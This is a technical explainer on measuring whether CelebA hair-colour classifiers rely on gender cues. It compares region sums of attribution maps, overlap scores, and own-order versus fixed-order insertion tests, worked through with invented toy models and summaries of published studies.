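| Attribution per pixel | 0.12 | 0.20 | Face |
| IoU, pixels above 70% of the maximum | 0.20 | 0.00 | Hair |
| IoU, pixels above 30% of the maximum | 0.13 | 0.71 | Face |

The hair has the larger share because it covers twice as many pixels, although the average face pixel scores higher. The overlap depends on the cut-off. A cut-off at 70% of the maximum score keeps only the 80 bright hair pixels, while one at 30% also keeps the whole face.

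For the question about gender, the signed sum of a region is probably the best starting point, because reliance is defined by a change to a whole feature, and a large area with faint scores can affect the output as much as a small area with strong ones. The attribution per pixel is then a check on the effect of the region's size. Overlap is the least informative of the three measures because it ignores how far each pixel's score is above or below the cut-off.

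### Overlap scores on CelebA

To do without a cut-off, Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, defined a version of IoU for continuous scores. Their maps come from Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient of the output to weight the feature maps of a late layer, usually the last convolutional one, and adds them up. They scale two maps *M*₁ and *M*₂ so that each sums to 1, then calculate

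Attention-IoU = Σ *M*₁*M*₂ / Σ ((*M*₁ + *M*₂)/2)²

where both sums run over all pixels. The result is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that do not overlap. The *mask score* compares a Grad-CAM map with the mask of a region. The *heatmap score* compares the Grad-CAM maps for two labels on the same photograph, such as "Blond Hair" and "Male". Both are averages over many photographs.

For the invented photograph, the formula gives 0.62 for hair and 0.67 for the face. These values should be compared with the score of an uninformative map, one with the same score everywhere, which is not 0. If the mask covers a fraction *a* of the picture, such a map gets 4*a*/(3*a* + 1), which is 0.73 for the hair and 0.50 for the face. The hair's score is therefore below this reference level, and the face's is above it. Comparing mask scores for one region across several networks makes sense, but comparing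 the hair's score directly with the face's can mislead.

Serianni and colleagues first tried the mask score on Waterbirds, where they could control the correlation between bird and background. As they raised the proportion of birds on the matching background from 50% to 100%, the mask score for the bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42, and worst-group accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.21. Accuracy fell by 74% and the mask score by 42%, although they describe the two declines as almost exactly proportional. Still, the score moves in the right direction when the network relies more on the background.

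The link was much weaker on CelebA, where the mask score had no strong relation to worst-group accuracy among 17 attributes with a matching mask. The networks recognised lipstick fairly well in every group, yet their maps for lipstick had a low mask score for the mouth. Serianni and colleagues suspect that the networks use other signs of gender, since lipstick and "Male" are almost opposites in this collection. A classifier can thus have good worst-group accuracy even when its maps mostly highlight the wrong part of the image. The comparison leaves out groups that make up less than 1% of the test set, and blond men make up about 1% of CelebA as a whole.

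The heatmap score compares attributes with gender more directly. "Blond Hair" and "Wavy Hair" both describe the hair, and the networks' predictions of them correlate about equally with "Male". The Matthews correlation coefficient, which ranges from 0 to 1 in absolute value for two yes-or-no labels, is 0.34 for blond hair and 0.37 for wavy hair. But the heatmap score with "Male", averaged over 20 trained networks, is 0.72 for blond hair and 0.65 for wavy hair. This gap is larger than it looks, because all the attributes score between 0.63 (black hair) and 0.94 (lipstick). The two sets of maps differ mainly around the eyes and nose.

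Serianni and colleagues tested whether the correlation in the training data causes this overlap by retraining the networks on equal-sized subsets in which the correlation with "Male" ranged from −0.5 to −0.1. They summarised the results with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. For wavy hair, the heatmap score fell as the correlation weakened (τ = 0.785), but for blond hair it did not change (τ = 0.007).

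They suggest that blond hair has a hidden confounder, an unlabelled property connected with both blond hair and "Male", and that methods which rebalance the groups might therefore struggle. The second suggestion is hard to reconcile with the large gains that Sagawa and colleagues got from Group DRO, which uses gender labels. Balancing the groups can evidently help a great deal, whether or not the attribution maps change.

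Eyebrow colour is a simpler candidate for the hidden property. The maps for "Male" are brightest around the eyes, eyebrows and mouth, and pale eyebrows are good evidence of blond hair in both women and men. A network that used eyebrow colour would keep a high heatmap score no matter how carefully the tester balanced the groups. Eyebrow colour would also be a spurious feature, but a different one from gender. Serianni and colleagues did not test this.

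Their results for "Mustache" show why scores should be broken down by group. The heatmap score with "Male" averages 0.90 overall, but it is 0.94 for people labelled as not male, 0.84 for men with a moustache and 0.82 for men without one. The networks seem to use general signs of gender to rule out a moustache on most women, and to use more specific evidence for men.

In *ViG-Bias*, Marani, Hanini and colleagues (2024) measured how much Grad-CAM maps overlapped the hair and the face. They made a mask for each with LangSAM, a program that finds regions from a text description. They scaled each map to run from 0 to 1, kept the pixels at or above a cut-off of 0.7, and calculated the IoU with each mask. In photographs that go against the correlation, such as those of blond men, the maps overlapped the face significantly more.

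This fits the low accuracy on blond men, but the measurement has two weaknesses. Marani and colleagues chose the cut-off by looking at maps, and in the invented photograph a different cut-off reverses the answer. Grad-CAM maps are also coarse. For a photograph 224 pixels wide, a ResNet's last layer usually has a 7 by 7 grid of cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. A bright cell at the hairline will cover more forehead on a man with short hair than on a woman with a full fringe, so some of the extra overlap may come from the haircut rather than the network.

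### Integrated gradients summed over face regions

IG scores individual pixels, so its region sums are less affected by this blurring at the edges. *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) used IG on a different task. The researchers asked commercial image models to edit AI-generated faces so that the person would "look gay" or "look straight", then trained classifiers to tell the two sets of edits apart. The classifiers were right 83 to 88% of the time. This shows that the image models apply consistent stereotypes, but it is not evidence about whether anyone can read sexual orientation from a face.

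To see which parts of the picture affected the result, they trained a simple classifier on top of CLIP, a network that links images with text. They calculated IG maps for the classifier and added up the scores within each of eight regions drawn by BiSeNet, a face parser. The shares below are rounded, and the last column combines nose, eyes, eyebrows, mouth and ears.

| Edited faces | Hair | Skin | Neck | Other parts |
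|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female-presenting, "gay" | 49% | 35% | 9% | 7% |
| Female-presenting, "straight" | 48% | 37% | 8% | 6% |
| Male-presenting, "gay" | 27% | 52% | 13% | 7% |
| Male-presenting, "straight" | 22% | 58% | 11% | 8% |

Datta and colleagues conclude that hair contributes substantially more to the distinction for female-presenting faces, where its share of the attribution is about twice as large. The shares support this only if hair area does not explain the difference, and the paper reports no correction for area. If hair also covered twice as much of the eight regions in female-presenting faces, its attribution per pixel would be the same for both groups. Long hair could easily account for a good part of the difference in share.

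The shares are all positive and add up to 100% over the eight regions, so they leave out the background and no longer distinguish positive from negative evidence. The paper also does not state which baseline it used. A hair-colour study that followed this design would need to report the baseline, the signs of the attributions and the areas of the regions.

Datta and colleagues relate the large hair share to the stereotype that lesbians have short hair. The numbers are compatible with that reading, but also with a classifier that used hair colour or parting, because a sum over the hair region includes everything the classifier uses there.

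### A region is not an attribute

The same pixels show hair's colour, length, wave and style, and all of these except colour can indicate gender. Serianni and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method, because an attribution map gives locations but no information about shape, colour or texture.

Serianni and colleagues met this problem with "Eyeglasses", which has a high heatmap score with "Male" (0.86) despite a modest correlation (0.26). Networks use the area around the eyes to detect both glasses and gender. To investigate, the researchers had to train new networks to predict "Male" using only pictures of people wearing glasses. The maps moved to the mouth, presumably because the glasses hid the useful features around the eyes. This suggests that the original networks used separate features that happened to lie close together.

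A third invented classifier makes the problem exact for hair. Let *l* = 1 stand for long hair and *l* = 0 for short hair. Model C is model A with hair length in place of hair colour:

*z* = −3 + 5*l* + 1*f*

When the baseline is a man with short, dark hair, IG gives the hair region the following scores. In both models, the face region scores 1 for each woman and 0 for the man.

| Person | Model A: probability | Model C: probability | Model A: hair score | Model C: hair score |
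|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-haired blond woman | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5 | 5 |
| Short-haired blond woman | 0.95 | 0.12 | 5 | 0 |
| Long-haired dark-haired woman | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0 | 5 |
| Short-haired blond man | 0.88 | 0.05 | 5 | 0 |

Model C relies on a feature that mainly distinguishes women from men, and it rejects almost every short-haired blond man. But for the long-haired blond woman, both models have a hair score of 5 and a face score of 1, so a tester would conclude from either map that the classifier relies mostly on hair, as it should. The region scores differ only for people with an unusual combination of hair length and colour. The tester should look for photographs of people with short blond hair or long dark hair, or edit the length of the hair in a photograph without changing its colour.

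In a real photograph, some evidence of hair length may lie outside the hair mask. A short-haired man's picture shows his collar or the wall behind him in places where a woman's long hair would be. A network that relies on hair length could use those pixels, and the region sums would count their attribution as clothing or background.

Such properties can help a network predict blond hair in CelebA. The tables of Noohdani and colleagues show wavy hair on 13,889 of the 29,983 blond people, or 46%, and on 50,855 of the 172,616 others, or 29%. Noohdani and colleagues also report, from looking at the pictures, that short hair is more common among people who are not blond. This is plausible given how few blond men there are, but nobody has counted. CelebA has no label for hair length, so a tester who wants separate region scores for short blond hair has to sort the photographs by hand.

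Some evidence suggests that trained networks pick up hair length. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) searched for spurious features in a network's late layers instead of in the image's pixels. They broke the activity of one layer into ten recurring patterns for each class and found the image patches where each pattern was strongest. For every misclassified photograph, they calculated how a small step towards the right answer would change the patterns. They flagged a pattern as a probable bias for "blond" if these steps tended to add it to photographs of blond people the network had missed and remove it from photographs of people the network had wrongly called blond.

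On CelebA, the method flagged about three patterns per network. An automatic program labelled the patches of one representative pattern with words such as "human hair" and "hair wig", and on inspection the patches seemed to share the shape and length of the hair, not its colour. None of the flagged patterns had a correlation above 0.4 with the "Male" label, but hair length is only one sign of gender. An IG map would place the effect of such a pattern largely on the hair, so a region sum would count it as proper use of the hair.

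When Vitry and colleagues suppressed the flagged patterns, worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8%, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. This suggests that the patterns contribute to the errors. Suppressing the same number of randomly chosen patterns gave a worst-group accuracy of 45.4%, but the standard error of 17.9 points makes this control less conclusive. Interpreting the patterns as hair length also relies on people looking at patches, which is open to the same objection as looking at a few maps.

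An experiment by Noohdani and colleagues shows how little dividing photographs into regions can achieve on CelebA. They used maps from a variant of Grad-CAM to cut each photograph into a high-scoring and a low-scoring part. They then combined parts of photographs with different labels and retrained the network's last layer on the combined images. Since they did not know which part contained the feature that defines the label, they tried assuming each in turn and compared worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

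| Collection | High-scoring part determines the label | Low-scoring part determines the label |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.4% | 22.6% |
| Dominoes | 19.6% | 89.2% |
| CelebA | 84.6% | 83.9% |

In Waterbirds and Dominoes, the right assumption made a difference of more than 60 points, so the maps had separated the two features well. In CelebA, it made almost no difference. Noohdani and colleagues think the high-scoring part covered only some of the hair, so both parts contained hair.

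Comparing whole maps might avoid the need for regions. Delzer and Bender used *spectral relevance analysis*, which calculates maps for many photographs and groups similar ones into clusters, in the hope that each cluster corresponds to one way of reaching the answer. Maps of the units in a deeper layer can work better than maps of pixels, because features that share the same pixels, such as the colour and length of hair, may involve different units. On handwritten zeros, half of them coloured red, the method produced two clusters, one for zeros that the network recognised by colour and one for those it recognised by shape. But Delzer and Bender report that the method works poorly with complex features and with severe imbalance between groups. Gender in a hair-colour task presents both problems, because many separate cues indicate it and blond men are rare.

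## Running the insertion game

Region sums can be no more accurate than the attribution map they come from. The insertion game tests the map, and with a small change it can also test the classifier.

### Where the game came from

In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) asked how to tell a good map from a bad one without relying on taste. In one of their examples, a map that marks every stroke of a handwritten 3 looks sensible but does not explain why the network answered 3 rather than 8 or 9, since those digits share most of its strokes.

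They built on *pixel flipping*, a test that Bach and colleagues had tried on handwritten digits in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. In one version, the researchers took a picture of a 3, computed a map for the wrong answer 8, and flipped the pixels that counted most strongly against 8. At some intermediate percentage of flips, the network classified the 3 as an 8, so the map had correctly identified the pixels that were preventing that answer.

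Samek and colleagues extended the test to colour photographs, where pixels have no obvious opposite value. According to Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, Samek's group replaced blocks of pixels, for example 9 by 9, with random noise, starting with the most important block. They stopped after 100 blocks, about a sixth of the picture, and averaged the results over many images. Of the three kinds of map they compared, layer-wise relevance propagation did best. Bach was an author of both that method and the new test.

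The word "game" comes from Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. In their *deletion game*, a computer searches for the smallest part of a photograph whose removal makes the score for a class collapse. It looks for a mask *m*, with values from 0 (delete the pixel) to 1 (keep it), that minimises

λ‖1 − *m*‖₁ + *f*_*c*(Φ(*x*; *m*))

The first term is the amount deleted, multiplied by a constant λ to penalize large deletions. The second is the score for class *c* after the function Φ has replaced the deleted parts of the photograph *x* with a constant colour, noise or blur. In the *preservation game*, the aim is instead to find the smallest part of the photograph that keeps the score high.

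Fong and Vedaldi also used such edits to check another method's map, which had highlighted the rear bumper of a truck. When they obscured the bumper, the network's probability for "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850, so the highlighted region had been evidence against "truck". But their own search sometimes found masks that fooled the network with odd patterns instead of removing the object.

### What Petsiuk and colleagues wanted

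In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) turned these games into a test that works for any map and needs no search. Most researchers at the time tested maps by comparing them with regions that people had drawn around objects. In the *pointing game*, a common version of this test, a map scores a hit if its brightest point falls inside the box drawn around the object. The score is the number of hits divided by the number of attempts.

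Such a test assumes that the network uses the object. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises cars partly by the road beneath them. A map that highlights the road is then correct, but the pointing game counts it as a miss. Similarly, if a hair-colour classifier relied on the face and the tester drew the box around the hair, a map that correctly highlighted the face would fail, while a misleading map that highlighted the hair could pass. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore wanted a measure that depends only on the network's output, not on human opinion about where the evidence should be.

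Insertion and deletion are two measures of how well an attribution map ranks pixels by importance. *Insertion* starts with a blurred copy of the photograph and restores the most important pixels first. *Deletion* starts with the original photograph and removes the most important pixels first. A good map should make the classifier's probability rise early during insertion and fall early during deletion. *REVEX* (2024), a study of explanations for video classifiers, prefers these measures to the original search for a smallest mask because the tester no longer has to choose a target probability.

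### The procedure step by step

For a map of a photograph that a network classifies as "blond", insertion works as follows.

1. Add up the red, green and blue scores of each pixel, keeping their signs, and sort the pixels from highest to lowest.
2. Blur the photograph until its details disappear. This is the starting image. Record the network's probability for "blond" as *p*₀.
3. Copy the next *N* pixels on the list from the photograph into the starting image, and record the new probability.
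4. Repeat step 3 until the photograph is complete.
5. Plot the probabilities against the fraction of pixels inserted, and calculate the area under the curve.

With *n* equal steps, the area is

insertion score = (1/*n*) × Σ_(*k* = 1 to *n*) (*p*_(*k*−1) + *p*_*k*)/2

A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels. The usual choice is to insert 224 pixels at a time, which takes 224 steps and 225 evaluations of the network. The pseudocode in *RISE* gives the first recorded value as the output for the original photograph, although the run starts from the blurred one. This is presumably a mistake, which would change the score very little over 224 steps but a great deal over two.

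For deletion, the tester sets pixels to a constant value instead of restoring them, and a lower area under the curve is better. Petsiuk and colleagues chose blur for insertion because the network might classify an oval patch on a plain background as a balloon. They chose a constant colour for deletion because a good classifier can often infer the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

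The area can be roughly converted to a share of the pixels. Hama and colleagues interpret a deletion score of 0.27 for a picture of an albatross to mean that the classifier stops recognizing the bird after about 27% of the pixels have been removed. By the same reading, an insertion score of 0.73 means that inserting about 27% of the pixels is enough to restore the classification. This works only when the probability moves between near 0 and near 1 in one fairly sharp jump.

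The score also depends on how confident the network is about the complete photograph. If the probability never exceeds 0.6, the area under the curve cannot exceed 0.6 either, however good the map is. *IDGI* (2023) therefore reports a second version of the score, which divides each probability by the one for the original photograph. A correction of this kind is necessary when comparing two classifiers rather than two maps of one classifier.

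### RISE and the first results

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the insertion game along with a new kind of attribution map, RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation). RISE hides random parts of a photograph many times and records when the probability stays high. It needs only the network's outputs, whereas IG also needs its gradients.

Each mask begins as a 7 by 7 grid whose cells are set at random to 0 or 1. The computer enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the photograph, shifts it by a random distance, and multiplies the photograph by it. The score of pixel λ is then

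*S*(λ) ≈ 1/(*E*[*M*] × *N*) × Σ_(*i* = 1 to *N*) *f*(*I* ⊙ *M*_*i*) × *M*_*i*(λ)

where *I* is the photograph, *M*_*i* one of *N* masks, ⊙ multiplication pixel by pixel, *f* the network's probability for the class, and *E*[*M*] the average mask value. (In this formula *N* counts masks, not pixels per step.) The result is approximately the average probability over the masks that leave the pixel visible. For ResNet-50, Petsiuk and colleagues used 8,000 masks per photograph.

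Model A shows how these scores differ from IG scores. Suppose a mask hides the blond woman's hair half the time and, independently, her face half the time, and that hiding a feature sets it to 0. The hair then scores 0.92 and the face 0.54. A feature the model ignored would score 0.50, because that is the model's average output probability over all masks. RISE therefore does not give ignored features a score of 0, and its scores do not add up to the change in the output, but it ranks the features in the same order as IG.

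Petsiuk and colleagues obtained the following results on the ImageNet validation photographs. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs for altered copies of a photograph, and the sliding window covers one square of the photograph at a time.

| Method | ResNet-50: insertion | ResNet-50: deletion | VGG16: insertion | VGG16: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.727 | 0.108 | 0.666 | 0.098 |
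| LIME | 0.694 | 0.122 | 0.617 | 0.101 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.677 | 0.123 | 0.615 | 0.109 |
| Sliding window | 0.662 | 0.142 | 0.592 | 0.116 |

RISE came first in all four columns. It is also the method most like the test, since both show the network partly hidden photographs. In the pointing game on another collection, PASCAL VOC, RISE beat every competitor with VGG16 but came third with ResNet-50, scoring 88.9% against 90.6% for the best method.

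ResNet-50 has better insertion scores than VGG16, but all four deletion scores are better for VGG16. Petsiuk and colleagues say that the values are better for ResNet-50 because it is the better classifier, but this does not explain the deletion scores. Each score evidently reflects how readily a network gives a confident answer on a damaged photograph, as well as the quality of the map, which matters when comparing classifiers.

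These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the test to rank maps. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports insertion and deletion scores for many IG variants. The ranking of even two closely related methods can depend on the network. On ResNet-18, plain IG has an insertion score of 0.519 and Guided IG 0.509, while on Inception V3 plain IG has 0.475 and Guided IG 0.488.

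### When the map determines the order

In the published version of the game, which can be called *own-order insertion*, each map determines its own insertion order, and the score is used to grade the map. Models A and B show that this version does not reveal which feature the classifier uses.

For the image of the blond woman (*h* = 1, *f* = 1), the game starts from *h* = 0 and *f* = 0, so only the hair and the face need to be inserted. For model A, IG scores the hair 5 and the face 1, so the hair goes in first. For model B the scores are reversed, so the face goes in first. The table also lists each model's run in the opposite order.

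| Model | Order | Start | After one feature | After both | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hair first (own order) | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| A | Face first | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| B | Hair first | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| B | Face first (own order) | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.69 |

Both models score 0.69 when the features are inserted in the order given by their own maps. This confirms that each map ranks its model's more important feature first, but the scores alone give a tester no reason to prefer one model to the other. A map that ranked the features at random would score 0.50 on average, so the baseline here is 0.50 rather than 0.

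No other order gives an area larger than 0.69. Hama and colleagues prove that IG always gives the order with the largest area if the output is a smooth, increasing function of a sum with one term per input. Models A and B have this form. A deep network usually does not, because the effect of one pixel depends on others. In that case, even well-founded scores may not give the best order.

Own-order scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to the choice of feature. A model that uses only the face, with *z* = −3 + 6*f*, scores 0.73 in its own order, higher than model A's 0.69. A model that gives hair and face equal weight, with *z* = −3 + 3*h* + 3*f*, scores 0.50. The score is thus higher when the evidence is concentrated in a few pixels. If retraining turned the equal-weight model into the face-only model, its insertion score would improve from 0.50 to 0.73 while its reliance on gender doubled.

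### A published use on hair colour

At least one study has applied IG maps and the insertion game to this question. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, trained ResNet-34 networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA. During training, they penalised abrupt changes in the network's outputs as the pixels change, on the theory that spurious features contribute less consistently across photographs than the features that define the label.

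They then computed an IG map for each network and inserted the pixels into an all-zero image in the order given by that map. For the photographs they show, the network with the penalty had a larger area under the curve than the ordinary network. They present the maps and the areas as evidence that the penalty suppresses the use of gender and promotes the use of hair.

The areas add little to that argument, because this is own-order insertion. We would expect a larger area if the new network relied more on hair, but also if it relied on fewer pixels of any kind, or if the penalty had made it less sensitive to incomplete pictures. The evidence for the claim about gender therefore has to come from the maps. Yang and colleagues also report the areas only for representative photographs, not as an average over a test set, and they acknowledge that reliably measuring this kind of improvement on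 natural images is an unsolved problem.

Yang and colleagues' accuracy figures are better evidence for their conclusion than the insertion score. Worst-group accuracy rose from 49.9% to 85.6%, while overall accuracy fell from 94.9% to 92.3%. The standard deviations for the worst group were 8.7 and 5.4 points, so the gain is far too large to be chance variation in training. This makes their conclusion plausible, but it doesn't show that the insertion score is a valid way to reach it.

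*Are Explainability Tools Gender Biased?* (2023) tests whether Grad-CAM maps are equally accurate for men and women. The maps come from detectors that distinguish a real face from an attempt to deceive a camera, such as a printed photograph. One detector was trained only on men, one only on women and one on both. The study uses the maps to set the order in which parts of each image are inserted or deleted, then compares the resulting curves for men and women. This again tests the maps and does not measure how much the detectors rely on gender or hair.

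### Rankings without magnitudes

Own-order insertion uses the ranking of the pixels in a map but ignores how far apart their scores are. A map that scores hair 5 and face 1 therefore gets the same result as one that scores them 3.1 and 3, even though that difference is essential for judging how much a classifier uses the face. The documentation of Xplique, a software toolkit from DEEL-AI, states this limit and adds that the number of steps may change the score drastically.

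The insertion game uses only the ranking of the scores, and dropping their signs can change that ranking. Suppose the tester explains model B's output for the blond man (*h* = 1, *f* = 0) with the dark-haired woman (*h* = 0, *f* = 1) as both the baseline and the starting image. His hair scores 1 and his face −5. If the tester ranks the signed scores, the hair goes in first and the insertion score is 0.73. Ranking by absolute value puts the face in first, and the insertion score drops to 0.27. DEEL-AI therefore advises users not to take absolute values of maps that contain negative scores.

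*Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* (Walker, Simon and colleagues, 2024) proposes a remedy called Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS). The paper first proves that adding the same constant to every pixel's score does not change the ordinary insertion score, because the pixels stay in the same order. Adding a constant can, however, make a map much less informative. If two pixels score 5 and 1, for example, adding 5 to both changes the ratio of their scores from 5:1 to 10:6.

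MAS compares two curves. The *model response* is the probability at each step, rescaled so that it runs from 0 to 1. The *density response* is the share of the map's total attribution that the inserted pixels hold:

DR_*k* = Σ_(*i* = 1 to *k*) |*A*_*i*| / Σ_(*i* = 1 to *n*) |*A*_*i*|

Here *A*_*i* is the attribution of the pixels inserted at step *i*. The distance between the curves is the *alignment penalty*, and the MAS insertion score is the area under the model response minus the area of the penalty. A map does well if a group of pixels with 30% of the attribution also produces 30% of the rise in probability.

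For model A and the blond woman, inserting the hair produces 92% of the rise, while IG assigns the hair 83% of the attribution. Rescaling raises the ordinary score from 0.69 to 0.71, and the penalty then lowers it to a MAS of 0.67. After the tester adds 5 to both of the model's scores, the hair's share falls to 63% and MAS to 0.56, while the ordinary score stays at 0.69.

Walker and colleagues illustrate the effect with a picture of a warplane. A noisy map from left integrated gradients, a variant of IG that keeps only the early part of the path, had a model response of 0.992, and a cleaner map from guided backpropagation had 0.975. Subtracting penalties of 0.183 for the noisy map and 0.067 for the cleaner one gave final scores of 0.809 and 0.908, so the cleaner map ranked higher.

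They regard this reversal as a correction, but they judge that the cleaner map should have won partly from how the two maps look. Guided backpropagation is also the method whose maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network. Preferring clean maps may therefore bring back some of the human taste that the insertion game was meant to exclude.

The evidence for MAS is stronger on consistency. Walker and colleagues used Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement, to test how consistently each measure ranked three kinds of map from picture to picture. With a ResNet-101 on 5,000 ImageNet pictures, α was 0.48 for ordinary insertion and 0.63 for MAS insertion. On a collection of aerial photographs, it rose from 0.02 to 0.16, which is still very low.

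Even a perfect measure of magnitude would not show whether the classifier relies on gender. Model B, with the face inserted first, gets the same MAS score as model A, 0.67. The penalty also assumes that attribution should be proportional to the change in probability, so it penalizes IG scores that are exactly right for the logit. The density response uses absolute values, so it treats a beard that lowers the output as though it raised it.

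### When the tester fixes the order

To learn about the classifier, the tester can use *fixed-order insertion*, which inserts the parts of the image in the same preset order for every model. With the hair first, model A scores 0.69 and model B scores 0.31. With the face first, the scores are reversed. The difference depends only on the models because no attribution map sets the order.

No published study appears to have used the insertion game in this way to compare a classifier that relies on gender with one that relies on hair. This use adapts the method of Petsiuk and colleagues. The most similar study is *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), which removed all information about hair length from pictures to see whether gender classifiers still performed worse for some groups than for others. The researchers chose the feature themselves, as in fixed-order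 insertion, but they removed it all at once and computed no curve.

With two features, the insertion score is ¼*p*₀ + ½*p*₁ + ¼*p*₂, where *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities with zero, one and two features in place. Only *p*₁ depends on the order of insertion. For model A, it is 0.88 with the woman's hair alone and 0.12 with her face alone. Half the gap between these values is 0.38, which is the difference between the two insertion scores, 0.69 and 0.31. It is therefore sensible to report the probability when one region is complete and the other is still missing, along with the insertion score.

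On a real photograph, the tester needs a mask for each region and has to settle some details that the published game leaves to the map:

- *The order within a region.* Inserting the pixels of the hair at random keeps the map out of the test. Sorting them by IG score would bring it back in.
- *The other pixels.* Background and clothing should go in at the same stage of every run, for example at the end.
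- *The horizontal axis.* If it counts pixels, a large region takes longer to complete, and this lowers the score of any run that begins with it. Suppose that the hair has twice as many pixels as the face. The model with equal weights would then score 0.42 with hair first and 0.58 with the face first, although it relies on both equally. Giving each region the same width on the axis restores 0.50 for both.
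- *The starting image.* It must contain neither feature. A blurred copy of a blond woman still shows blond hair, so the starting image of the original game is unsuitable here.

For photographs of blond men, the area under the insertion curve can hide a model's reliance on gender. Suppose a run starts from the dark-haired woman and inserts a blond man's hair, then his face. Model A's probability for "blond" goes from 0.12 to 0.95 and then to 0.88, while model B's goes from 0.88 to 0.95 and then to 0.12. The area is 0.73 for both models, but inserting the man's face lowers model A's probability by only 0.07 and model B's by 0.83. The size of this last step is the result that matters for these photographs, because it shows the effect of changing the face while the hair stays blond.

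Fixed-order insertion still tests which region a model relies on, not which attribute of that region. Model C, which relies on hair length, scores 0.69 on a photograph of a long-haired blond woman when the hair is inserted first, the same as model A. A high hair-first score rules out heavy reliance on the face for that photograph, but not reliance on hair length.

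## Where the insertion score misleads

In both own-order and fixed-order insertion, the network classifies partly hidden pictures. Its output depends on the pixels the tester reveals, but also on what fills the gaps and how the network handles pictures unlike its training images. Some of these influences raise the score and others lower it, so a tester needs to know the direction of each.

### A starting image that already looks blond

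Petsiuk and colleagues start the insertion game from a blurred photograph. Blurring leaves blond hair blond, so a hair-colour classifier may well recognise it before any sharp pixels are inserted.

To see how this would affect the scores of models A and B, suppose that blurring a photograph of a blond woman keeps her hair colour but removes every cue in her face, so the run starts from *h* = 1 and *f* = 0.

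| Model | Order | Score from a start with neither feature | Score from the blurred start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hair first | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| A | Face first | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| B | Hair first | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| B | Face first | 0.69 | 0.74 |

All four scores rise, and for model A the ranking of the two orders reverses. Inserting the hair has no effect because the blurred starting image already shows its colour, so the face looks more important than the hair in a model that relies mostly on hair. Blur therefore inflates the insertion score of blond photographs and hides reliance on hair colour.

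This is a calculation, not a measurement on a trained network. The nearest published evidence is in *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024). *Back to the Baseline* compares ways of filling the gaps, but does not include blur. It tests an ImageNet-trained ResNet50 on pictures containing only the filling. For some fillings, the network predicted a class with high confidence, so a picture that looks empty to a person can still contain evidence for a network.

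The tester can reveal this problem with no extra work by reporting the first point of the curve, *p*₀, next to the area. In the example, *p*₀ is 0.88 for model A and 0.12 for model B, which shows that model A's probability had little room to rise. Rescaling the curve to begin at 0 and end at 1 doesn't repair the run, because model A would still score the wrong way round, with 0.25 for hair first and 0.75 for face first. If *p*₀ is high, the tester needs a different starting image.

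Predictions of "not blond" have the same problem with a dark starting image. If a run for a dark-haired man starts from *h* = 0 and *f* = 0, model A's probability of "not blond" is 0.95 throughout, so every order scores 0.95. To explain such predictions, including the errors on blond men, the tester should start from a picture that the network classifies as blond with high confidence.

### Pictures unlike any photograph

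Halfway through a run, the network's input is something like a sharp head of hair around a blurred face. This image is out of distribution, so the network may give a strange output for reasons unrelated to the missing part.

Picard and colleagues studied how much the result depends on what fills the hidden pixels. They tried 11 replacement schemes: plain colours, random noise, shuffled pixels, and images with scrambled frequency components. They ranked the attribution methods under each scheme, using 14,000 attribution maps for a ResNet50. The deletion ranking changed from scheme to scheme, while the insertion ranking stayed much the same.

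They argue that this stability is a poor reason to trust insertion because it comes from a fault. For each intermediate picture, they measured the distance between the network's internal representation of it and that of the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, whereas most of the deletion score came from images close to the training data. The exact percentage depends on the distance at which an image counts as out-of-distribution. An insertion run starts with a picture far from any photograph, so the map that brings it close to the training data in the fewest steps wins, whichever scheme the tester uses. The insertion ranking was also less stable for a vision transformer, which they tested with nine schemes and 6,000 maps.

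In a test of hair colour, strange pictures may push the network towards answering "not blond" by default, the kind of behaviour that Zhang and colleagues suspected. A low probability for blond hair around a missing face could then mean that the network relies on the face, or only that it cannot handle heads without faces. The hair-first run alone would therefore overstate reliance on the face. Comparing it with the face-first run cancels part of the error, but only if a missing face and missing hair distort the network's output about equally.

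Picard and colleagues also show that the way a tester replaces removed pixels affects the ranking for a model that adds up weighted pixels, *f*(*x*) = Σ *w*_*i* *x*_*i* + *b*. If the tester sets removed pixels to zero, the best order follows *w*_*i* *x*_*i*, the weight times the pixel value. IG with a zero baseline, gradient times input, occlusion and RISE all produce that order. If the tester instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed pixel, the best order follows the weight *w*_*i* alone, which is the order the plain gradient and SmoothGrad give. Both results hold for insertion as well as deletion.

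One line of algebra covers both cases. Replacing the pixel value *x*_*i* with *r*_*i* lowers the output by

*w*_*i*(*x*_*i* − *r*_*i*)

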